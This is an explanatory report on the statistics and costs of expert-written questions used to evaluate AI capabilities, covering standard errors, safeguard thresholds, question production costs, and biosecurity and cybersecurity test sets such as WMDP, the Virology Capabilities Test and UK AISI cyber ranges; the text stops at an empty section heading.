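# Expert-written questions in AI capability evaluations: what they cost and how much information each added one brings

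## Expert-written questions and what a score on them estimates

AI companies and governments test what AI models can do. In specialist fields such as biology and cybersecurity, much of that testing uses questions that experts write and check by hand. For example, a virologist might describe a failed experiment and ask the model to find the mistake. A scoring rule marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's score is the share it got right. Companies use such scores when they decide how tightly to restrict a new model. Few people can write these questions, and writing them takes a long time, so whoever commissions them must decide how many to buy.

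Suppose an evaluator has 200 specialist biology questions, and a new model answers 120 of them correctly, scoring 60%. Good human experts score 55% on the same questions, and the evaluator's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that matches the experts. Specialists could write another 200 questions of the same kind. Whether the evaluator should pay for them depends on what the 60% estimates and whether a more precise estimate would change what happens to the model.

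### Items, benchmarks and capability evaluations

An item is one scored unit of a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as an individual question or problem. Items vary widely in size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes the scoring of a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Each question sets out a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a single item combines several judgements into one score. The 36 virologists whom SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%.

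An item can also be a task with a defined success test. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, allowed its human experts up to five hours for each task. Every model attempted every task ten times, which counts as ten trials of one item. The evaluator with 200 questions can likewise add trials by using more computing time to rerun the model, but needs the specialists to add items.

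A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. Usage varies, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that many people say "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise.

### Who commissions the questions and what the scores decide

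Developers pay for many of these sets themselves. OpenAI built 60 multiple-choice questions for its biology tests with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It also rewrote 108 questions from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, so that models had to answer in their own words. For another set, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to transcribe 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and write three questions on each. Each question was based on a realistic error and the failed result it would produce. Other experts then reviewed all 156 questions.

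Governments have also begun to gather questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme in which researchers and domain experts contribute datasets that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In return, NIST tests leading models on the datasets and gives the contributors the results. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its own benchmarks in mathematics and software.

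Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call evaluations the primary evidence for deploying generative AI in high-stakes settings. In biology, developers explicitly link evaluation results to decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards for models rated "High", meaning they could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI set an indicative threshold for each of its four question sets, based on the performance of human experts. Astra passed three of the four, and the company treated the model as High as a precaution. Anthropic makes a similar judgement under its own labels. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, and applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections.

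These companies also draw on red-teaming, outside testing and laboratory studies, so no single question set settles the matter. But a question set produces a number that a company can compare with a threshold set in advance, so it is worth paying to make that number reliable.

### Why a score is an estimate

OpenAI and NIST use a set of 200 questions to measure the skill that the questions sample. The specialists who wrote them could have picked other procedures and other mistakes, and on those the same model might have scored 57% or 64%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) formalizes this by treating the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The observed score is then an estimate of the model's true average score on that population. According to the paper behind *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results,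 the field has mostly reported this estimate without an error bar, as though it were the true average.

Chance affects a model's score in two ways. The sampled questions may happen to be easy or hard, and a model that generates its answers with some randomness may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Miller shows that the two variances add. Their relative sizes differ between tests, even when the scores are similar. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about spotting invalid logic, the questions were more similar in difficulty, and the models' results on each question varied more.

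*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the NIST page summarises, sets out a statistical model for evaluations. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The data showed that one model was better on those questions, but not that it was better on similar questions in general. The evaluator with a safeguards policy needs the generalized figure because a person seeking help with a pathogen may ask questions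 that are not in the test.

The super-population is a convenient fiction, though. A small group of specialists writes the questions to a set of instructions, and reviewers reject some; no one draws them at random from a larger pool. A score can therefore estimate, at most, performance on the further questions that such a group would have written and such reviewers would have passed. For TroubleshootingBench, those are questions about procedures that the recruited scientists happened to have used. Sampling theory cannot be used to determine how closely those questions resemble the work of making a weapon.

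### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For items marked right or wrong it has a short formula. Score each item 1 or 0, and let p be the share correct. The variance of a single mark is then p(1−p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

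standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A model that answers 60% of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 50% to 70%. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 questions and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For the 200 questions in the opening example, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 53% to 67%.

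The formula assumes that the items are independent. Three questions about one laboratory procedure are not quite independent, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

The results below come from applying the formula to the scores that OpenAI published for Astra. Those scores are "refusal-adjusted", meaning that OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success to get a cautious upper bound on what the model could do.

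| Question set | Items | Expert-based threshold | Astra's adjusted score | Standard error (points) | Distance from threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 63.11% | 2.7 | +32.1 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 45.37% | 4.8 | −8.6 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 90.00% | 3.9 | +10.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 63.46% | 3.9 | +27.1 |

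On the virology set, the model scored about twelve standard errors above the threshold, too far to be plausibly explained by luck with the questions. The ProtocolQA score is closer to its threshold of 54%. Its 95% interval runs from 36.0% to 54.8%, which just includes the threshold, so a model whose true average matched the threshold could have scored this low by chance. The threshold is itself an estimate from 19 scientists.

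Whatever its standard error, a score can be uninformative because the benchmark is saturated or misleading because it is contaminated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them, which can raise the model's score above what it would achieve on questions it had never seen. OpenAI describes its 60-question set as uncontaminated because neither the company nor Gryphon Scientific ever published it, but suspects that this set and TroubleshootingBench are at or near saturation and is considering retiring both.

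### Three meanings of "more information"

Miller says that adding questions is the simplest way to reduce the variance of a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, against the budget. Neither says when to stop adding questions, and part of the difficulty is easy to miss because people use "more information" to mean three different things.

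In statistics, precision is the inverse of the variance. For a score on n right-or-wrong items, it is n/(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. If the items are independent and of similar quality, precision grows linearly with n, so going from 200 items to 400 doubles it, and the four-hundredth item adds as much as the first. By this measure, only cost gives an evaluator a reason to stop adding items.

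The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so the same doubling, from 200 questions to 400, cuts it by 29%, from 3.5 points to 2.4 when the score is 60%. Choosing a target standard error determines how many questions are needed. A target of 3 points takes about 267 questions, which means buying 67 more rather than 200, and a target of 2 points takes 600. The target has to be chosen on other grounds, and a small standard error doesn't ensure that a test can distinguish between models. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions has a standard error of only 1 point, but the test may be too easy to separate it from its rivals.

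Third, people may mean a better decision, which depends on how far the score is from the threshold that triggers action. Suppose the score stays at 60% as the set grows. If the threshold were 40%, the first 200 questions would already have settled the decision. If it were 55%, as in the opening example, the 95% interval would lie entirely above the threshold at about 370 questions, so adding 200 would be enough. If it were 58%, the evaluator would need roughly 2,300 questions, so adding 200 would not settle the decision.

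The value of extra questions also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the policy requires safeguards only when the evaluator is confident that the model has reached expert level, another 200 questions may well decide the case. Some developers instead apply safeguards when they cannot rule out the risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that this was Anthropic's stated reason for putting Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Under such a rule, a model that scores 60% against a threshold of 55% already gets the safeguards, and new questions matter only if they could rule out the risk. For the whole interval on 400 questions to fall below 55%, a model that answered 120 of the first 200 correctly would have to answer no more than about 80 of the new 200 correctly. That is a drop of about four standard errors, which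 is too unlikely to justify paying for the new questions.

Astra's result on ProtocolQA is a real case of the same kind. With the score unchanged, another 108 questions would have doubled the precision and lowered the top of the interval to 52%, putting the model below the threshold with some confidence. But the model's scores on three other sets were already above their thresholds, and OpenAI was treating it as High as a precaution, so a firmer result on the fourth set probably would not have changed that classification.

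## The cost of producing one usable question

The evaluator with 200 biology questions needs to know what the next 200 will cost. A specialist's fee for writing each question is only part of the cost, because reviewers reject many drafts, someone has to check the answers to the rest, and some mistakes are found only after the benchmark is in use.

Few organisations publish what this work costs them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, is one of the better documented cases. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* how many questions survived each stage and what the organisers offered for them.

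### Recruiting and drafting

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

The prize money comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but nobody could order more questions at that price. At most 550 questions won a prize, so at least 1,950 of the public ones earned their writers no prize money. Those writers worked for the chance of a prize and for credit as authors. An evaluator who wants 200 private questions on one narrow subject has far fewer potential writers, and will probably have to pay for every draft, including the ones that fail.

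Each submission needed the question, the correct answer and a detailed explanation of the solution. The answer had to be short enough for a machine to check, so the organisers ruled out open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice and the rest ask for an exact answer. This format makes scoring easy but drafting harder, because the writer has to turn a good idea into a question with a single checkable answer. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone who helped to choose problems for mathematics competitions recalls how hard it was to find creative ones with numerical answers.

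### Screening against current models

Before any reviewer saw a draft question, the submission system tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to get the question wrong, except that one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

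An attempt was not always a new question. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to revise the question, for instance by adding answer choices, which could lead to another attempt. The 70,000 attempts therefore don't show how many hours contributors spent on failed drafts, and those hours don't appear in any budget because the organisers paid only for winning questions.

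Screening takes a few model calls and spares reviewers from reading questions that models can already answer. But it also lets faulty questions through more easily than sound ones. If an author writes down the wrong answer, the system marks a model's correct answer as a failure and sends the question on to review.

Keeping only the drafts that models fail can greatly increase the share with wrong answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts have wrong answers, and models fail on 16% of the sound ones. About 155 sound drafts get through, along with all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 16% before a reviewer has read anything. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens to some degree whenever models can solve most of the sound drafts.

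### Review, revision and answer checking

In the first round of review, people with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 and wrote comments to help the author improve it. Each question received one to three reviews. For the second round, the organisers chose the most thorough reviewers, who read the earlier comments, reread the questions and scored them on a new scale. The organisers approved the final set of questions.

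| Stage of Humanity's Last Exam | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts put to the models | over 70,000 | |
| Questions that went to expert review | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 | 19% |

Fewer than 4% of attempts became public questions. The share that passed review was somewhat higher, because the organisers kept some of the accepted questions in a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

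The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. At that rate, the first round, with one to three reviews for each of 13,000 questions, took between 650 and 3,250 hours, or 16 to 78 minutes for each question in the public set. Reviews of graduate-level material could be this short because the instructions excused reviewers from verifying a solution if this would take more than five minutes. Reviewers mostly judged whether a question was clear, hard and within the rules.

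To check the answers properly, the organisers separately had experts audit a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and then had another 200 audited. They finally estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. In a further check on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%.

Reviewers who dispute a question's official answer are sometimes wrong. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. Phan and colleagues calculate that if one dissenting expert had been enough to judge a question faulty, the rate for biology, chemistry and health questions would have been 25% instead of 18%. An evaluator who pays for only one checker per question may therefore throw away good questions. A reliable verdict requires paying several experts and giving the question's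 author a chance to reply.

After release, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes and checked each report by hand. They also recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full, and removed questions that anyone could answer with an easy web search. They planned to keep correcting and extending a second version, HLE-Rolling.

Checking all 2,500 public questions before release by solving each in full would have taken 10,000 hours, assuming four hours per question. At $100 an hour, also an assumption, that would have cost $1 million, twice the prize pool. Four hours is reasonable for hard material. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days.

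### From a fee to a cost per usable question

These stages can be put into one formula:

cost per usable item = (drafting + review) / (yield × share without errors) + fixed cost / number of items

Drafting and review are what the evaluator spends on each draft. Yield is the share of drafts that pass review and enter the final set, and the share without errors is the fraction of that set that is sound. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a draft becomes a usable question. The fixed cost covers what the evaluator needs regardless of the number of questions, such as a project lead, written instructions and submission software. The number of items counts only usable questions.

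As an invented example, suppose a specialist charges $300 to draft a question and reviewing it costs $200. Reviewers accept 40% of drafts, and 10% of the accepted questions turn out to be faulty. The fixed cost is $100,000, and the evaluator wants 300 usable questions.

($300 + $200) / (0.4 × 0.9) + $100,000 / 300 = $1,389 + $333 = about $1,722

Each usable question costs nearly six times the writer's fee. The evaluator has to pay for about 833 drafts to get 300 usable questions.

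An evaluator extending an existing set may not have to pay the fixed cost again. Without it, each added question costs $1,389, and another 200 cost about $278,000. This assumes that the same specialists are available and have not used up their best ideas. If their best ideas are used up, the second batch will have a lower yield than the first.

The cost per usable question depends heavily on the share of drafts that reviewers accept. If they accepted only 19%, as in the second stage of Humanity's Last Exam, the cost in the example would rise from $1,722 to about $3,260. A moderate error rate adds much less. If another $100 of review per draft cut the faulty share from 10% to 5%, the cost per usable question would rise from $1,722 to about $1,912, because the evaluator would pay for the extra review on every draft but gain only a few more usable questions.

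I would be wrong to conclude from this alone that the extra review is a waste.

The formula counts a faulty question as lost money and assumes that someone finds and removes it for free. One that nobody finds stays in the set and distorts every score, and preventing that may well be worth $190 a question.

The order of the stages also affects the cost. The formula assumes that reviewers read every draft, but a cheap screen against current models can come first. Suppose half the drafts fail the screen and reviewers accept 80% of the rest, so that the yield is still 40%. The evaluator now pays for review only on the drafts that pass:

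$300 / (0.4 × 0.9) + $200 / (0.8 × 0.9) = $833 + $278 = $1,111

That is $278 less per question than before, leaving out the fixed cost in both cases.

### What the published prices count

Very few real figures exist to put into this formula, and the ones that do exist count different things.

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, with 30 tasks for each. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) give an outside estimate of $566,296 for its cost, or about $429 for each of the 1,320 tasks. They took OpenAI's statement that an average of five people reviewed each task, assumed that each review lasted 109 minutes, and multiplied the total time by the mean hourly wage in the occupation. That is about nine hours of review per task, at an average of roughly $47 an hour.

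The estimate excludes drafting because OpenAI did not report how long it took. The 109 minutes is the average time reviewers needed to judge a model's work on a task, which stands in for the time needed to review the task itself. Wan and colleagues call their confidence low to medium and say the true cost was probably higher. They had some reason to prefer a high figure, since they were comparing GDPval with their own machine-written questions, which cost under $1,000 in total. But most of what they left out would have made GDPval look even more expensive. If writing a task took one eight-hour day at the same average wage, the cost per task would be about $800.

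The only public figure for FrontierMath's total funding is an informal estimate of $400,000 to $2 million, posted on an online forum. The estimate was based on job advertisements. One offered a project lead $200,000 a year for about seven months. Another offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem, with a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time work. The low estimate covers only the lead and the cheapest problems. The high estimate adds 60 full-time contractors for three months and 50% for overheads.

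The forum author assumed about 1,000 problems, which was too many. OpenAI commissioned 300 and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. With 300 problems, the same calculation gives a lower total of between $190,000 and $1.14 million. But the cost per problem rises from roughly $400–$2,000 to about $630–$3,800, because the lead's salary and the contractors' base pay are spread over fewer problems.

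| Benchmark | Total | Per item | What the figure counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | $200 | Prizes that the organisers offered | Unpaid drafting, review, staff |
| GDPval | $566,296 | $429 | Review time at mean wages, as Wan and colleagues estimate it | Drafting, rejected tasks, staff |
| FrontierMath | $190,000 to $1.14 million | $630 to $3,800 | Advertised pay for 300 problems, with overheads in the high case | Rejected drafts, repair after release |

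The figures in the table suggest that a carefully reviewed expert question costs more than a few hundred dollars when all the labour is paid. They don't show which benchmark was the most expensive to make. The $200 for Humanity's Last Exam is low because volunteers did much of the work, and the $3,800 for FrontierMath is high because the forum author assumed a large full-time staff that may never have existed. An advertisement also shows only what an organisation was willing to offer.

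### What specialists earn for this work

Wages are the largest input to most of these estimates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) analysed pay for over 1,000 legal, medical, engineering and financial professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a recruitment platform. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those in the top quartile for task difficulty and credential scarcity earned 35% to 50% more, while those on routine tasks earned almost no premium.

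The researchers also divided the tasks into four groups by difficulty. After controlling for the worker's field, credentials and experience, they found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest group than in the easiest. It remained large when they also controlled for how long the task took. They conclude that employers pay for scarce judgement as well as effort, and they expect replacement questions to become more expensive as models improve.

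There is reason to be cautious about this result, partly because micro1 supplies the labour whose scarcity the paper describes and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The comparison also relies on workers' own reports of what they earn in their main jobs. Finally, a surgeon who would earn less on the platform than in the hospital probably never signs up, so those who do sign up will tend to earn more on the platform than in their main jobs, even if specialists are not especially scarce.

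More importantly, a pay premium alone can't tell us the cost of a question, which also depends on how many hours it takes and how many drafts fail. Much of the work on the platform may also have nothing to do with writing test items. The premium is mainly useful for correcting estimates that use ordinary wages. Adding 15% to 25% to the GDPval figure, for example, raises it from $429 to between $493 and $536 per task. Adding a day of drafting would change the figure more, so uncertainty about hours matters more here than uncertainty about pay.

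### Finding and repairing faulty questions

Questions written by paid experts can still contain serious errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were correct and began a human review. On 12 June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

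The less difficult problems also had errors. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in the three lower tiers and 19 of the 50 research-level problems (38%) in Tier 4.

If 42% of questions were faulty instead of 10%, the cost in the invented example would rise from $1,722 to about $2,490 per usable question. That estimate is too high if most faulty questions can be fixed, as in Epoch's case, where 135 of the 147 faulty questions were kept. Correcting an answer or clarifying a statement still takes expert time, but the question doesn't need a new idea. An evaluator in this position would probably spend the most on finding the errors, because the sound questions have to be rechecked too.

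Experts can use statistics to choose which questions to check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that all questions in a benchmark measure one underlying skill. If so, a model that passes one question should be more likely to pass the others. For each question, they calculate how strongly success on it correlates with success on every other question, and take the average. A low or negative average means that stronger models tend to do no better on the question than weaker ones, or even worse, which can happen when the official answer is wrong.

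Bad scoring can also make a question unusable. For one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it marked models wrong for writing prices the way the question did.

The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks and had reviewers inspect the 50 questions it flagged as most suspicious in each. On the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. Earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, so a random 50 of those would have contained about four invalid ones. The 84% covers only flagged questions, so it doesn't show how many faulty ones remained among the rest. On GSM8K, no single version of the method found all the known faults.

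Even a small share of faulty questions can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues write that an earlier audit found about 5% of GSM8K questions invalid, and that correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. When all the models in a comparison score close to 100%, much of the remaining difference between them can come from the faulty questions.

A private biology benchmark is a poor fit for this method. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, and a company that keeps its questions secret will usually have tested far fewer. Truong and colleagues also tried o1 as a first reviewer on 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid. But nearly all of the faults were in the scoring, and leading models could already solve almost every problem in the set. A model that can't solve a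 question has much less basis for telling whether the official answer is wrong or the problem is hard. Expert questions are most useful when models can't solve them, so people will probably have to do more of the checking for those questions.

### Running the questions on each new model

An evaluator pays once to write a question, but pays again to run it on each new model. The question's total running cost is the cost of one attempt, times the number of attempts per model, times the number of models.

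Running models on a short question costs little compared with producing it. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the evaluator runs ten attempts on each of 20 models, the total is $20, against $1,722 to produce the question in the example above. Tasks for AI agents, which work through many steps and use tools, can cost far more to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on common tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per attempt. At this price, ten attempts on each of 20 models would cost $368 per task.

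Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, one pass through the test cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. On PaperBench, where an agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, a full evaluation costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper, including $66 for another language model to grade the work.

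Repeating attempts multiplies the cost. The same article estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would have cost $320,000 instead of $40,000. Correcting a benchmark can also mean paying to run models again, because old answers to a question are of little use once its wording has changed.

Testing models on a set of questions sometimes costs more than producing the questions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems that Bloom chose from a public list of 652. The problems already existed, and nobody had to work out their answers because a computer program checks whether a model's proof is valid. But each model may spend up to $300 on each problem, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400, and testing the first five could have cost up to $102,000. An evaluator who added 200 questions with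 the same spending limit would pay up to $60,000 more to test each new model, even with only one attempt at each question.

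## Why biology and cybersecurity questions cost more

In the invented example above, which came to $1,722 per usable question, the evaluator could find a specialist to write for $300 and show the draft to any qualified reviewer. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often can't count on doing either. Few people know how to rescue a failing virus culture or break into a company's network, and much of what they know has never been published. Some questions they could write would help an attacker, so someone has to check each one for danger as well as mistakes. To test whether a model can attack a computer system, the evaluator also has to build a system for it to attack.

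Even so, one of the best-documented question sets in these fields was also one of the cheapest.

### WMDP: over 4,000 questions for $200,000

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wanted a test of dangerous knowledge that any researcher could use, because AI companies kept their own tests private. They also wanted to measure "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge from a trained model. More than twenty universities, consultancies and companies took part, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*.

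The experts started with threat models, descriptions of the steps an attacker must take. These ran from choosing an agent to releasing it in biology, and from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it in cybersecurity. They then wrote questions an attacker might face along the way. They devoted 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions to finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, because attackers often find that stage the hardest.

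Publishing a test with direct questions about how to make a weapon would help people make one, so the writers asked about closely related knowledge instead. Their questions covered research that comes before a dangerous step, less sensitive parts of the same topic, or a single component of a weapon. A model that answers more of these questions correctly can probably provide more of the dangerous information too, though the questions don't test that directly.

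At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. To screen for hazards, experts also flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information, and the organisers dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts read each question in those fields and judged whether it was too sensitive to publish. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls on weapons and dual-use technology.

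This screening takes time even when a question passes, and it doesn't improve the answers. The first release had 1,932 biology and chemistry questions. If each of the two additional experts took five minutes per question and charged $100 an hour, their reading cost about $32,000, or $17 per question.

Screening also reduces the number of usable questions. The organisers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about 7% of those that would otherwise have gone into the set. Somebody had already written these questions, and they may have been sound. Li and colleagues used them privately to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive ones. Two fairly small open models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that the proxy works for much stronger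 ones.

WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in its first release. The conference version by Li and colleagues has only 3,668 questions, which raises the minimum to about $55 each. The total comes without a breakdown, so it may leave out time that universities and companies donated.

At this price, an evaluator gets a short question with four possible answers. Epoch AI says many of the WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on them probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

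In 2024, GPT-4 already answered 82% of the biology questions, 60% of the chemistry questions and 52% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%. By June 2025, Epoch AI considered the biology and chemistry parts largely saturated. Models have improved much since then, so those parts are of little use for comparing today's leading models. Epoch AI's review did not cover the cybersecurity questions.

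### Practical knowledge in virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the virology questions in OpenAI's results above, to measure a more practical skill. Many of its troubleshooting questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. The writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet.

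This limits who can write the questions. WMDP questions could start from a published paper. The original ProtocolQA questions were public laboratory protocols with inserted errors, so the correct protocol supplied the answer. Epoch AI faults this method because the inserted errors may not resemble real ones and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

A good troubleshooting question has no published answer to copy, so it helps if the writer has seen the experiment fail and found out why. The writer also needs to know which wrong explanations a competent colleague would find plausible, since those make the best false statements. A reviewer with a general biology degree can check whether the question is clear, but probably can't tell whether the answer is right. Writing and reviewing therefore both need people who have done the procedure or something close to it, and there may not be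 many of them in a narrow branch of virology.

The evaluator then needs more of these specialists to take the test, because without a human baseline nobody could tell whether a model that scores 40% is better or worse than a specialist. SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, with access to the internet.

That figure understates how much the experts knew, because the scoring is all-or-nothing. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get credit for only about 21% of questions with seven statements. The baseline is still useful because the models were scored the same way. Outside the test, an adviser who is right about most of the possible causes could still help a lot.

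SecureBio's baseline required work beyond writing the questions. As an example with invented figures, suppose three virologists answer each of the 322 questions, and each virologist spends 20 minutes per question and charges $150 an hour. That takes 322 hours and costs $48,300, or $150 per question. At that rate, an evaluator who adds 200 questions would spend another $30,000 on baselines. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to assume that the new questions are exactly as hard for humans as the old ones, an assumption few could defend if the model's score were close to the experts'.

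Someone who has written or reviewed a question can't also be a fair test-taker for it, so a question with one writer, two reviewers and three test-takers needs six different people. They can swap roles on other questions, but only ones they haven't seen. A team preparing a second batch might therefore run short of test-takers before it runs short of ideas for questions.

Recruiting and testing people also takes time, and models improve while the evaluator waits. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, the model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. SecureBio says publicly available models had surpassed the experts many months before the test could confirm it. A cheaper, rougher test might have shown this earlier.

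The extra effort produced better questions. Epoch AI considers the virology test substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or ProtocolQA, and in June 2025 it was the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated. Finding out whether a person could carry out a procedure by hand would still take a laboratory trial.

### Cybersecurity tasks and the systems they need

A WMDP question on cybersecurity might ask what a piece of code does. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a piece of text, called the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the model's answer with the flag. Building the task is harder because someone has to set up the server, plant a weakness that can be found, and solve the task to prove that it is possible.

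The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used both public and private tasks of this kind. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public competitions provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of players have already tried the challenges. However, players also publish their solutions, which a model may have read. AISI avoids this problem when it commissions its own tasks, but then it has to find people to solve them for a baseline.

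According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's set of self-contained tasks has 95 items, while WMDP has thousands of questions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those.

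Cost is probably part of the reason. Timing three experts on an eight-hour task takes 24 hours of skilled work, or $3,600 at an assumed $150 an hour. The baseline alone would then cost more than twice as much as an entire question in the invented example.

Capture-the-flag tasks also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem notes that most of them run on a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another. A company's network has different operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and software that detects intruders. An attacker has to explore the network, follow leads that turn out to be useless, and use information found on one machine to get into another.

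AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. Ghanem gives several reasons why suitable ones are scarce. Most existing ranges train people on one weakness at a time. Software can generate ranges automatically, but it struggles to produce a coherent network, where a document on one machine contains a clue about another, so a person has to design those connections. The people with the right skills are also busy defending real networks, which Ghanem thinks is probably a good thing. Their fee may therefore understate what society loses when they build a test instead.

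### The Last Ones

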